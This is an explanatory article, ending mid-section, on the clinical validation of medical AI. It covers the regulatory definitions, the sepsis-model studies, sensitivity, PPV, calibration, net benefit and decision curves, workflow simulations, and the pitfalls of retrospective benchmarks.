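# Clinical validation of medical AI: testing whether a model is useful in care, not only accurate

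## What clinical validation is and how it differs from testing a model

Clinical validation tests whether a medical AI system achieves its purpose for its intended patients in real care. Technical evaluation, which regulators call analytical validation, is narrower. It checks whether a model reliably turns its input, such as a chest X-ray or a set of blood results, into the correct output. A model can do well on the technical test and still be of no use, because its correct output may only repeat what the doctor already knows or may arrive too late for treatment.

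### A correct warning that comes too late

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, contributes to roughly one in three deaths in American hospitals. Patients who receive antibiotics and fluids promptly are more likely to survive, so hospitals want early warning. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, supplies a model that uses each patient's record to calculate a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of six or more triggers an alert.

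Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, reviewed the scores from 77,582 stays at that hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They measured accuracy with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. They then dropped every score that came after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since any of those orders suggests that someone already suspected sepsis. The AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

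In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one such order before the patient met the formal criteria. The model bases its predictions on the record, which includes those orders, so the high score late in the stay probably reflected the doctors' own suspicion. Researchers call this label leakage. Donna Tjandra, who co-wrote the study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that testing on data recorded after clinicians already suspected sepsis "can make the model's performance appear strong" but doesn't match what would help them.

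Leakage may not explain the whole fall to 0.47, because an order for a lactate test is only a rough sign that someone suspects sepsis, and an early cut-off leaves the model with fewer test results. The cause matters little to a doctor. An alert could bring treatment forward in the hours before anyone suspects sepsis, but in those hours this model could not distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it.

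Epic has since produced a second version of its sepsis model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), its AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 across four health systems when tested against signs that clinicians had recognized sepsis. Among the patients it correctly flagged, its median lead over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across sites. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) also reports little or no loss of AUROC for predictions made before orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics, although a cut-off at the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75 under one definition of sepsis. Developers can therefore avoid late warnings, and evaluators can detect them, provided they cut off the data at the right moment. A lead of several hours gives clinicians a chance to act sooner,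 but a different kind of study is needed to show whether they do and whether fewer patients die.

### Three questions about a product

In June 2017, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published definitions for the clinical evaluation of "software as a medical device", meaning software that serves a medical purpose independently of any medical hardware. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, issued the text as guidance that December under the title *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017). It divides clinical evaluation into valid clinical association, analytical validation and clinical validation, and calls for evidence of all three for every product.

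Suppose a company writes software that analyses a 30-second wristband recording and reports whether the wearer has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The company intends family doctors to use it on patients over 65 with no known rhythm disorder, so that those who have the condition can start medicine to prevent clots.

Valid clinical association means a sound link between what the software reports and the condition it targets. Here the company could cite textbooks and professional guidelines, since a particular kind of irregular heartbeat defines atrial fibrillation. A product based on a newer link would need fresh evidence. The IMDRF gives the example of software that combines mood or pollen count with measurements such as gait and blood pressure to detect an early decline in health.

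Analytical validation tests whether the software processes its input correctly and gives accurate, reliable and precise output. The company would run the software on stored recordings that heart specialists had already read, then count how often its readings matched theirs. It would also check whether the answer stayed the same across repeated recordings from the same person under the same conditions (repeatability), and when the operator and the wristband changed (reproducibility).

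Clinical validation tests whether a model's output achieves its intended purpose in the target population, in the context of clinical care. The company now has to test its product in family practices. In many older patients the abnormal rhythm comes and goes, so a 30-second recording could miss it. Doctors might distrust the result and do nothing, or might treat people whose brief episodes carried so little risk that the medicine's side effect, bleeding, outweighed the benefit. Any of these failures would defeat the product's purpose, and the company's tests on stored recordings would not reveal them.

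Clinical validation depends on a stated intended use, meaning the patients, users, setting and decision the system is meant for. Under the IMDRF scheme, a manufacturer states how serious the condition is and whether the output will treat or diagnose it, drive the patient's management or only inform that management. These two factors determine which of four risk categories the product falls into, and independent review of the evidence matters more as the risk rises. A manufacturer that cannot produce the evidence may change the software or narrow the intended use to one that the evidence supports. The wristband company, for instance, might offer its product to heart clinics instead of family practices.

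Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* that American regulators judge a product by what its manufacturer claims for it rather than by what it can do. A wearable that records heart rate during a drug trial may not count as a medical device, but the same wearable does if it is sold to diagnose atrial fibrillation.

The 2017 text was never binding. The FDA withdrew its version on 6 January 2026, according to the agency's *Withdrawn or Expired Guidance*, a list of documents that no longer represent its current thinking. The forum still lists the original, IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), as final.

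### Two meanings of the same term

People who develop biomarkers (measurable signs of a bodily process, such as a protein in the blood) use "clinical validation" in a less demanding sense than the IMDRF does. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, defines it as establishing that a test "acceptably identifies, measures, or predicts the concept of interest". The glossary has a separate term, clinical utility, for the conclusion that a given use of a test will lead to a net improvement in health or provide useful information about a disease or its treatment.

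Goldsack and colleagues extended this usage to digital measurement, covering wearable sensors and the algorithms that process their signals. Engineers first verify the sensor at the bench, for example by fixing an accelerometer to a platform that shakes with a known motion. Analytical validation then tests the algorithm on people, comparing, say, its estimate of walking speed with a motion-capture system's. Clinical validation establishes that the resulting number reflects a meaningful state, such as the progress of a disease, in a defined group of patients. The scheme does not cover utility, and Goldsack and colleagues accept that a product could pass every stage and be useless if patients cannot work it. *Women's Health Wearables* (2026), a review, still defines the final step as asking whether a measure represents a relevant state in the intended population.

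The IMDRF definition of clinical validation includes part of utility. It requires a "clinically meaningful" output, which the text defines as a positive impact on the health of an individual or a population. The text is not quite consistent, though, because its examples of suitable measures include both the number of patients a doctor must treat for one to benefit and plain accuracy figures, which can be excellent even when nobody's health improves. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, by the FDA statisticians Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023), has a similar inconsistency. It defines clinical validation by "clinically meaningful outcomes" but then treats diagnostic accuracy as the key assessment of a model.

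Other professions use "validated" in other senses. *Modernizing and designing evaluation frameworks for connected sensor technologies in medicine* notes that drug companies may call a system "validated" if it complies with good-practice rules, and software engineers may do so if it meets its specifications. A buyer therefore learns little from hearing that a product is "clinically validated". For the imaginary wristband, the phrase could mean that its readings identify atrial fibrillation in patients over 65, or that its use in family practices led to better treatment.

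From here on, clinical validation has the broader IMDRF meaning of testing whether a model's output achieves its intended purpose in the target patients within real care. A model has clinical utility if using it improves decisions or health once its harms and costs are counted. The two overlap because most medical software is meant to improve decisions or health, but a model can achieve its purpose without having clinical utility. For example, a program meant to shorten the wait for a scan report may succeed in that while patients do no better and the hospital pays more.

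### The ladder of evidence for diagnostic tests

The distinction between accuracy and usefulness in care is older than medical AI. When computed tomography (CT) scanners spread through American hospitals in the 1970s, doctors argued over how to judge an expensive machine that produces images but does not treat patients. The National Academies' *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, drawing on 1977 work by Fineberg and colleagues, proposed judging a test by its safety, technical quality, accuracy, effect on treatment and effect on the patient's health. It also separated efficacy, the benefit under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, the benefit in ordinary practice.

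The best-known version is the six-level hierarchy for scans in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991). It is easy to apply to software too.

| Level | What investigators examine | Evidence for the imaginary wristband |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical quality | The recordings are clear enough to analyse |
| 2 | Diagnostic accuracy | The software separates patients with atrial fibrillation from those without |
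| 3 | Effect on the doctor's diagnostic thinking | Doctors come to suspect the condition in patients they had thought healthy |
| 4 | Effect on the plan for the patient | Doctors prescribe medicine they would not otherwise have prescribed |
| 5 | Patient outcomes | Fewer patients have strokes, and bleeding does not cancel the gain |
| 6 | Costs and benefits to society | The health gained justifies what the programme costs |

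Fryback and Thornbury argued that success at each level is necessary for success at the levels above it, but does not guarantee it. For example, the first Epic model's accuracy looked respectable over a whole hospital stay, which is level 2. But an alert for possible sepsis does not change the mind of a doctor who has already ordered a blood culture, so the model is likely to fail at level 3, which would rule out success at any higher level.

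A test can be evaluated without a study at every level of the hierarchy, although people have often read the hierarchy as a schedule with one study per level. If a trial finds that a test prevents strokes, doctors must have acted on the results, whether or not anyone recorded their thinking. That thinking is also hard to record. At the University of Michigan in 1972 and 1973, researchers collected doctors' diagnoses before and after an X-ray examination of the urinary tract. They also hoped to learn how much the images changed treatment, but the doctors resisted writing a treatment plan for a patient who had not yet had the X-ray. Sometimes evidence of accuracy is nearly enough by itself, for instance when a new test finds the same patients as an established one and an effective treatment already exists for them.

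### How to read the accuracy figures

Measuring a model's accuracy means comparing its output with a reference standard, the best available way to establish whether a patient truly has the condition. For atrial fibrillation, this might be a specialist's reading of a full electrocardiogram. The best available method can still be poor, which is why Goldsack and colleagues put the common phrase "gold standard" in quotation marks. A label is the answer attached to a case in the training or test data. Ideally it comes from the reference standard, but it may be wrong.

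Sepsis illustrates the difference well because it has no single decisive test. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the first version of the model in two public emergency departments in Houston. The researchers labelled a patient as septic if a standard organ failure score rose by two points and clinicians had ordered both blood cultures and antibiotics. If nobody suspected that a patient had sepsis, those orders would be missing and the patient would be labelled as not septic, so a correct alert would count as a false alarm.

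The study covered 145,885 visits in 2023. The investigators counted an alert from the model as correct only if sepsis began within the next six hours.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 550 | 6,633 |
| No alert | 3,180 | 135,522 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 550 / (550 + 3,180), or 14.7%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 135,522 / (135,522 + 6,633), or 95.3%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 550 / (550 + 6,633), or about one in thirteen. A doctor who receives an alert needs PPV, because sensitivity and specificity are calculated from patients' true state, which the doctor does not yet know. PPV is lower when a condition is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

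A specificity of 95.3% means very little here, because Ostermayer and colleagues simulated an alert that fired at random and its specificity was 95.5%. Sepsis is uncommon, so any alert that rarely fires will stay silent for nearly all patients without it.

The figures also depend on the definition of a correct alert. When the investigators counted sepsis at any point in the hospital encounter, sensitivity rose to 41.5% and PPV to 31.4% for the same alerts from the same model. The difference comes from 1,703 flagged patients who had sepsis outside the six-hour window, and whom the table above therefore places under "No sepsis". The higher figures don't show whether an alert came before sepsis began. In half of the encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after.

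All these numbers are for a threshold score of six. A lower threshold would catch more cases but raise more false alarms. The AUROC summarises how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds, so it is useful for comparing models but does not show how an alert set at a particular threshold will perform. In the Michigan data, the model had an AUROC of 0.87 but a PPV of 16%, so about five in six flagged patients did not have sepsis. The AUROC also does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates, or net benefit, which weighs the cases found against the false alarms.

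Many programs reject images they classify as too poor to read, and leaving these cases out can also inflate the reported sensitivity. Chen and colleagues warn that the rejected images may be the difficult ones. Suppose that among patients with a disease, a program flags A, misses B and rejects C. Without the rejected cases, sensitivity is A / (A + B). Chen and colleagues recommend also calculating the worst case, A / (A + B + C), which counts every rejection as a miss. With 80 flagged, 10 missed and 30 rejected, sensitivity falls from 89% to 67%.

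### The usual order of studies

Developers normally start by estimating a model's accuracy on data they already hold, from the same pool of patients that supplied the training cases. These estimates tend to be too high, so the next step is external validation, in which investigators take the finished model and, without changing it, test it on patients from another place or period. A hospital may then run a silent trial, in which the model runs on live patients but the clinicians treating them do not see its output. Other studies involve the users, for example by having radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. Randomised trials compare patients whose clinicians have the model with patients whose clinicians do not. They measure either process outcomes, meaning what clinicians do (such as prescribing a drug), or patient outcomes, meaning what happens to patients (such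 as death). Monitoring continues after a product goes on sale, and its results may lead the manufacturer to change the software or its intended use. Few products go through all of these stages, and some hospitals start using a model before anyone has tested it on their own patients.

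## How usefulness can be calculated from accuracy

Before committing to a trial, a hospital can use accuracy figures to estimate whether a model is likely to do more good than harm. The hospital needs the model's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold where clinicians will act, the share of patients who have the condition, and a judgement of how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. Developers often quote the AUROC first, but it does not provide any of these.

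### What the AUROC leaves out

A receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) equals the model's average sensitivity across all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. But a hospital uses only one threshold, or perhaps a few. If its doctors will accept false alarms in at most a tenth of the patients without the condition, then nine-tenths of the range being averaged comes from thresholds they will never use. Two models with the same AUROC can have very different sensitivities in the remaining tenth.

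The AUROC also does not account for prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. It compares one random case with one random non-case, so it can be the same whether the condition affects one patient in two or one in a thousand. It also uses only the order of the predicted risks. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. In a test on 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then appear not to need the more extensive surgery.

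The AUROC doesn't account for the consequences of errors either, so Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUROC is high enough to make a model "useful". They still reject the criticism that it misleads when a condition is rare, because it was only ever a measure of ranking. They are more critical of the usual alternatives. The area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity, leaves out the patients whom a model correctly spares from treatment. Counting only the part of the AUROC where sensitivity is acceptable doesn't solve the problem of irrelevant thresholds, because requiring 90% sensitivity can imply very different trade-offs, depending on specificity and prevalence. They recommend reporting the AUROC together with a calibration plot, the spread of predicted risks and a measure that accounts for the consequences of errors, such as net benefit.

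### Where the net benefit formula comes from

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient whose risk of having a condition is r. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has it, compared with leaving that person untreated, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. The expected gain from treatment is

rB − (1 − r)H.

At a low risk this is negative and at a high risk it is positive. In between lies the risk at which the doctor would be equally content to treat or to wait. Call it p. There the two terms are equal, so pB = (1 − p)H, and therefore

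H/B = p/(1 − p).

The threshold p, the lowest risk at which a doctor would treat, therefore determines how much a false alarm counts relative to a missed case. A doctor with a threshold of 10% considers a false alarm one-ninth as bad as a missed case, and will accept up to nine unnecessary treatments to reach one patient who needs treatment. At 5%, the doctor accepts up to 19, and at 40%, up to three for every two patients who need it.

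Now apply the model to n patients and treat everyone it flags. The true positives (TP) gain B each and the false positives (FP) lose H each, so the total is TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by n gives the average per patient, and dividing by B expresses it in units of one correctly treated case:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p).

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces this sum of profits and losses to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce. The formula has no separate term for missed cases, but it accounts for them through B, the benefit of treating a sick patient rather than leaving that patient untreated. Each missed case leaves the sum lower by B than it would have been if the model had caught it.

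The threshold depends on the treatment as well as the disease. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but, in 1% of those who take it, causes a side effect as harmful as a heart attack. For a patient at 10% risk, the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect. The benefit and harm are equal, so the threshold p is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, p would be 5%.

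### One model at two prevalences

For example, a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% might be used on 10,000 patients. If doctors would treat anyone whose risk is at least 10%, the harm of a false positive counts as one ninth of the benefit of a true positive.

| | 5% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 500 | 100 |
| True positives | 400 | 80 |
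| False positives | 950 | 990 |
| PPV | about 30% | about 7.5% |
| Net benefit | +0.029 | −0.003 |

At 5% prevalence, the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.095/9 = +0.029, equivalent to finding 294 of the 500 cases with no false alarms. At 1%, it is 0.008 − 0.099/9 = −0.003. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, so these patients would be better off if their doctors ignored the model, even though its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

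Net benefit is positive when PPV is higher than the threshold risk p, and negative when it is lower. The Houston sepsis alerts had a PPV of 7.7% over six hours, so they do net good in that window only if they prompt something a doctor would order at a risk below 7.7%. A quick look at the patient might qualify, but a course of antibiotics for everyone flagged is more doubtful.

A model also has to beat the policy of treating everyone. In the example, that policy scores −0.056 at 5% prevalence, far worse than the model. As the condition becomes more common, the fifth of cases that the model misses matter more, and above a prevalence of one-third, treating everyone is better. With these figures, the model is worth using only where between about 1.4% and 33% of patients have the condition.

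### When the predicted risks are wrong

Suppose the model in the example flags patients whose predicted risk is at least 10%. At 1% prevalence, it flags 1,070 people, but only 7.5% of them have the condition, so the model is poorly calibrated. If its predicted risks had matched the true ones, it would have flagged fewer patients, and net benefit would not have fallen below zero.

In a smaller example that isolates the effect, a model sorts 1,000 patients into a group of 200, of whom 40 have a disease, and a group of 800, of whom 32 have it. The true risks are 20% and 4%, and doctors again treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 10%. One version of the model predicts these risks correctly, another predicts a quarter of the true risks (5% and 1%), and a third predicts three times the true risks (60% and 12%).

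| Predicted risks | Sick patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Net benefit | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 160 | +0.022 | 0.69 |
| Four times too low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Three times too high | 72 | 928 | −0.031 | 0.69 |

All three versions rank the patients in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. But the first leads to treatment for the right group, the second to treatment for no one, and the third to treatment for all 1,000 patients.

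Real models differ in the same way. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a test in two million patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

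The simplest check on calibration is to divide the number of cases that occurred by the number the model predicted. For ADNEX the ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than predicted. Errors can cancel out and still give a ratio of 1, for example if a model exaggerates high risks and understates low ones. A calibration plot shows these errors because it compares predicted risk with the observed rate across the whole range of risk.

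Calibration often worsens when a model moves to a hospital where the disease is more or less common, or when treatments and referral habits change over time. A model that fits the peculiarities of a small training set too closely will also make predictions that are too extreme. The direction of the error is not always easy to predict. One model for blocked coronary arteries overestimated risk in Innsbruck, even though the disease was more common among patients there (44%) than among those used to develop the model (31%).

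Miscalibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Statisticians can use data from local patients to refit the link between predicted and observed risk, which changes the predicted risks but not their order. But someone has to notice the problem first. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of models for heart surgery, reports that studies of machine learning models omit calibration more often than any other measure, and that even those claiming external validation frequently leave it out.

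### How to read a decision curve

Net benefit at a single threshold applies only to doctors who use that threshold. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposed calculating it over a range of thresholds and plotting the results. The horizontal axis shows the threshold, p, and the vertical axis shows net benefit. The plot has one line for each model or test, one for treating everyone, and a flat line at zero for treating nobody. The reader looks for the highest line within the range of p that is reasonable for the decision.

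Vickers and colleagues explain the plot with an invented study of men who have a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that can signal prostate cancer. One in ten of them has a high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment. The usual practice is to take a biopsy from all of them. A second test with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90% could select the men who need one. The formula gives these points on the curve:

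| Threshold p | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy those with a positive test | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.082 | +0.038 | 0 |
| 5% | +0.053 | +0.035 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | +0.030 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.125 | +0.018 | 0 |

The lines for the test and for biopsying everyone cross at a threshold of about 7%. A man who fears cancer enough to accept a biopsy at a 5% risk is better off having one without the test, because the test misses six in ten dangerous tumours. The test is worth having for a man who would want a biopsy only at a risk of 10% or more. The study also includes a prediction model with an AUROC of 0.79, whose line is the highest at every threshold above 2% or 3%. Vickers and colleagues stop the plot at 20% because they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before a biopsy.

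Where treating everyone is the normal practice, a model's benefit is easier to understand as treatments avoided. Dividing the model's gain in net benefit over treating everyone by p/(1 − p), where p is the threshold probability, gives the number avoided per patient. At a threshold of 10%, using the prediction model is equivalent to sparing about 40 in every 100 men an unnecessary biopsy without missing any high-grade cancer.

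A high net benefit may be only slightly better than that of treating everyone. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 without, which gives a net benefit of 0.44. Extensive surgery for all 894 women would have scored 0.43, because nearly half had cancer. The model's contribution is the difference, which is equivalent to sparing about 13 women in 100 an unnecessarily extensive operation with no cancer missed. That gain is well worth having, but it can't be worked out from the AUROC of 0.91 or the net benefit of 0.44 alone.

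In principle any gain in net benefit is worth taking, but using a model may burden patients, for instance if it needs a blood sample. To account for this burden, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients one would put through a perfect test to find one case. If the answer is 100, one subtracts 1/100, or 0.01, from the net benefit. The net benefit of the model in the earlier example would then drop from 0.029 to 0.019 at 5% prevalence.

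Researchers can draw a decision curve using only the data an accuracy study already collects, but many don't. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* (2026) found that studies of models for appendicitis in children seldom report one.

### Limited staff, ignored alerts and treatments that fail

The formula assumes that somebody acts on every flag. If doctors in the 5% example ignore nine in ten flags at random, true and false positives both fall by 90%, and net benefit drops from 0.029 to 0.003. A clinic with room for only a tenth of the flagged patients loses the same amount if it picks them at random, but less if it starts with those at highest risk.

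If a treatment works less well than expected, the threshold p for giving it should be higher. If the heart drug described above cuts risk by a twentieth instead of a tenth, the right threshold is 20%, and doctors who keep prescribing at 10% will do net harm to every patient whose risk is between 10% and 20%. If the drug does not work at all, no risk is high enough to justify it, and even a perfect model would have no benefit.

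In a 2019 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, *Making Machine Learning Models Clinically Useful*, Shah, Milstein and Bagley argued that evaluation must cover how people will use a model and what follows from its use, as well as its discrimination and calibration, according to a summary on the forum of OHDSI, a network of health data researchers. Shah, of Stanford, has since described an assessment in three parts, covering the model, the policy and capacity for acting on it, and the harms and benefits of the action. An article from Stanford applies this assessment to the standard equation for predicting heart disease. The equation passes easily because it predicts well, most institutions have a policy on the risk at which to prescribe statins, the drugs are plentiful and most people benefit from them.

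Few models' predictions lead to treatment so easily. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) studied a model that predicts death within 12 months, so that staff can ask patients what care they would want near the end of life. Net benefit fell substantially once the analysis allowed for staff who had no time for the conversation and patients who went home before it could happen. An outpatient service that followed up the missed patients recovered part of the loss. A hospital would probably help patients more by setting up that service than by adding staff on the wards.

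Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, include resource limits in the net benefit formula. Their "realized net benefit" is the net benefit that remains under a constraint such as a fixed number of intensive care beds. If the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, it regains some of the lost net benefit, but each false alarm then does more harm because it takes a bed from surgery.

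Other researchers simulate the whole path from prediction to treatment. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) used records of 19,331 surgical admissions to a Los Angeles hospital, 969 of which were followed by an emergency readmission within 30 days. It compared two established scores, HOSPITAL and LACE, with two regression models, one of which used laboratory results. In the simulation, a clinician could see eight patients per working day and chose those at highest predicted risk.

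| Model | AUROC | Net benefit at p = 10% | Readmitted patients seen beforehand, working Mondays only | Working Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOSPITAL | 0.72 | 0.0049 | 86 | 437 |
| LACE | 0.74 | 0.0050 | 91 | 456 |
| Regression without laboratory results | 0.73 | 0.0053 | 155 | 502 |
| Regression with laboratory results | 0.85 | 0.0181 | 258 | 672 |

The first three models have almost the same AUROC and net benefit. But a clinician who works only on Mondays reaches far more of the right patients using the regression that omits laboratory results than using HOSPITAL or LACE. Those two scores are available only on the day of discharge, so the clinician never sees a high-risk patient who leaves on a Tuesday, whereas the regression's result is available as soon as surgery is over. Much of the difference disappears when the clinician works all week.

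Mišić and colleagues also estimated the money saved, assuming that a visit from the clinician prevents 10% of readmissions. On the full-week schedule, the clinician costs $453,750 over the period studied, and the savings with every model still exceed that. But if visits prevented only 5% of readmissions, the programme would lose about $136,000 with HOSPITAL, and only the regression with laboratory results would save enough to cover the clinician's cost.

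A Stanford project has turned this kind of simulation into reusable software called APLUS. Its *Tutorial (PAD)* applies the software to three models for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs, with AUROCs of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.81. In one version of the workflow, an alert appears while the patient is with a doctor, who may order a blood pressure test and then refer the patient to a specialist. In the example settings, the doctor has an 80% chance of reading the alert and a 95% chance of then ordering the test, and the patient has an 80% chance of completing the referral. About 61% of correctly flagged patients who need a specialist therefore reach the appointment queue (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80). The tutorial also cites studies in which doctors overrode up to 96% of alerts. If doctors read only 4% of alerts, about 3% of these patients would reach the queue, and it would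 hardly matter whether the model's AUROC was 0.81 or 0.96. Patients in the queue compete for two appointments a day on three days a week and give up after 30 days.

In the other workflow, a team of nurses reviews all the day's predictions together so they can put the patients at highest risk first. For each workflow, the software calculates the benefit patients receive as a share of what they would receive without any limits. A hospital can then see whether it would gain more from a better model, another specialist or a different way of handling alerts.

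Such studies remain rare. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, reviewed 275 publications on AI and the quality of care and found that 13 measured workflow or process and four included formal economic evaluations. Some developers now plan such studies from the start. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a 2026 protocol for a model to detect an inherited connective tissue disorder, includes an APLUS simulation to be run before the team spends much on implementing the model.

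### Who chooses the threshold, and does anyone follow it?

A fair objection to net benefit is that it depends on the threshold probability p, which is a value judgement. *Decision curve analysis revisited* accepts that p will vary between clinicians and between patients. A developer could also choose a threshold that makes the product look better.

Vickers and colleagues reply that investigators should agree on a reasonable range of thresholds before they look at the curve. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range of 5% to 40%, and the model beat both treating everyone and treating nobody throughout that range. People who prefer different thresholds within it can therefore still agree to use the model. If a model leads in only part of the range, Vickers and colleagues would usually call its benefit unproven. They warn against finding the thresholds where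 a model does well and then telling patients to adopt them.

A doctor cannot act on a patient's risk of 40% without a threshold p for deciding whether that is high enough to treat. Many researchers pick the cut-off that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, but Van Calster and colleagues point out that this implicitly sets p equal to the prevalence. For a condition that affects 1% of patients, it means accepting 99 false alarms to find one case, whether the treatment is a vitamin tablet or an operation.

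This reply is convincing but incomplete, because each point on a decision curve still applies the same exchange rate between benefit and harm to everyone in the data. If a biopsy would harm older patients more than younger ones, each group needs its own curve.

The other main objection is that net benefit is calculated from hypothetical decisions. Doctors may overrule the model, and the simulations replace that uncertainty with assumptions, such as that 10% of readmissions are prevented. The calculation is therefore most trustworthy when it shows no benefit. If a model does worse than treating nobody even when everyone follows it perfectly, there is little reason to pay for a trial. A positive result is a reason to run a randomised trial, which measures the benefit directly.

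Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a 2025 paper, shows that a model can do harm and still look accurate. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, and doctors respond by withholding a treatment that would have helped them. The patients then do badly, and the prediction appears to have been right. The paper also proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it does not lead to better treatment decisions. When a warning leads to treatment that saves lives, fewer of the flagged patients die than the model predicted, so its calibration gets worse.

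## Retrospective test sets and benchmarks, and why they can mislead

A retrospective test runs a model on past patients and compares its output with what doctors eventually found. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases that any developer can use, so different models can be given the same test. Both are common because they need no new patients. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of AI agents that carry out medical tasks in several steps, and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small panels of experts.

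### How a retrospective test works

Suppose a hospital wants to test software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. It collects several years of past X-rays and labels each one, perhaps using the radiologist's written report. It then divides the patients into two groups. The developers train and adjust the model using only the first group's X-rays. When they have finished, they run the model on the second group's X-rays, called the held-out set, and count how often its output matches the labels.

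Labels taken from diagnosis codes can mislead, though the codes are convenient because every hospital stores them. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that coders usually assign them for billing after the patient has gone home. Because the codes don't record when doctors made the diagnosis, a test built on them cannot show whether a model's warning would have come in time. Some codes also refer to a condition that doctors considered and then ruled out.

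The held-out set also loses its value if developers test on it repeatedly. If they try twenty versions of a model on it and publish the best score, part of that score is luck.

A well-built test set is good for comparing versions of a model, because each version can be run on the same X-rays. Suppose an old and a new version give the same answer on 940 of 1,000 X-rays, and on the other 60 the new version is right 40 times and the old one 20 times. The new version is two percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the improvement is probably real. If each version had been tested on a different 1,000 X-rays and had got about 90% of them right, the standard error would have been about 1.3 points, and a two-point gain could easily be chance.

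The test also screens out weak models with little effort. A model that misses half the pneumonias in its own hospital's archive is unlikely to do better in a busy clinic, so a low score is a good reason to stop, provided the labels are accurate. A high score is harder to interpret because several faults in a test can produce one.

### Cases that do not resemble ordinary patients

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft built a diagnosis benchmark from 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses such cases because they are difficult and instructive. The researchers acknowledge that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false positives. A program that wrongly suspects rare diseases in patients with minor complaints, such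 as a sore throat, would not lose marks for this on the benchmark.

In a family practice, where serious disease is rare, it would send many people for needless tests.

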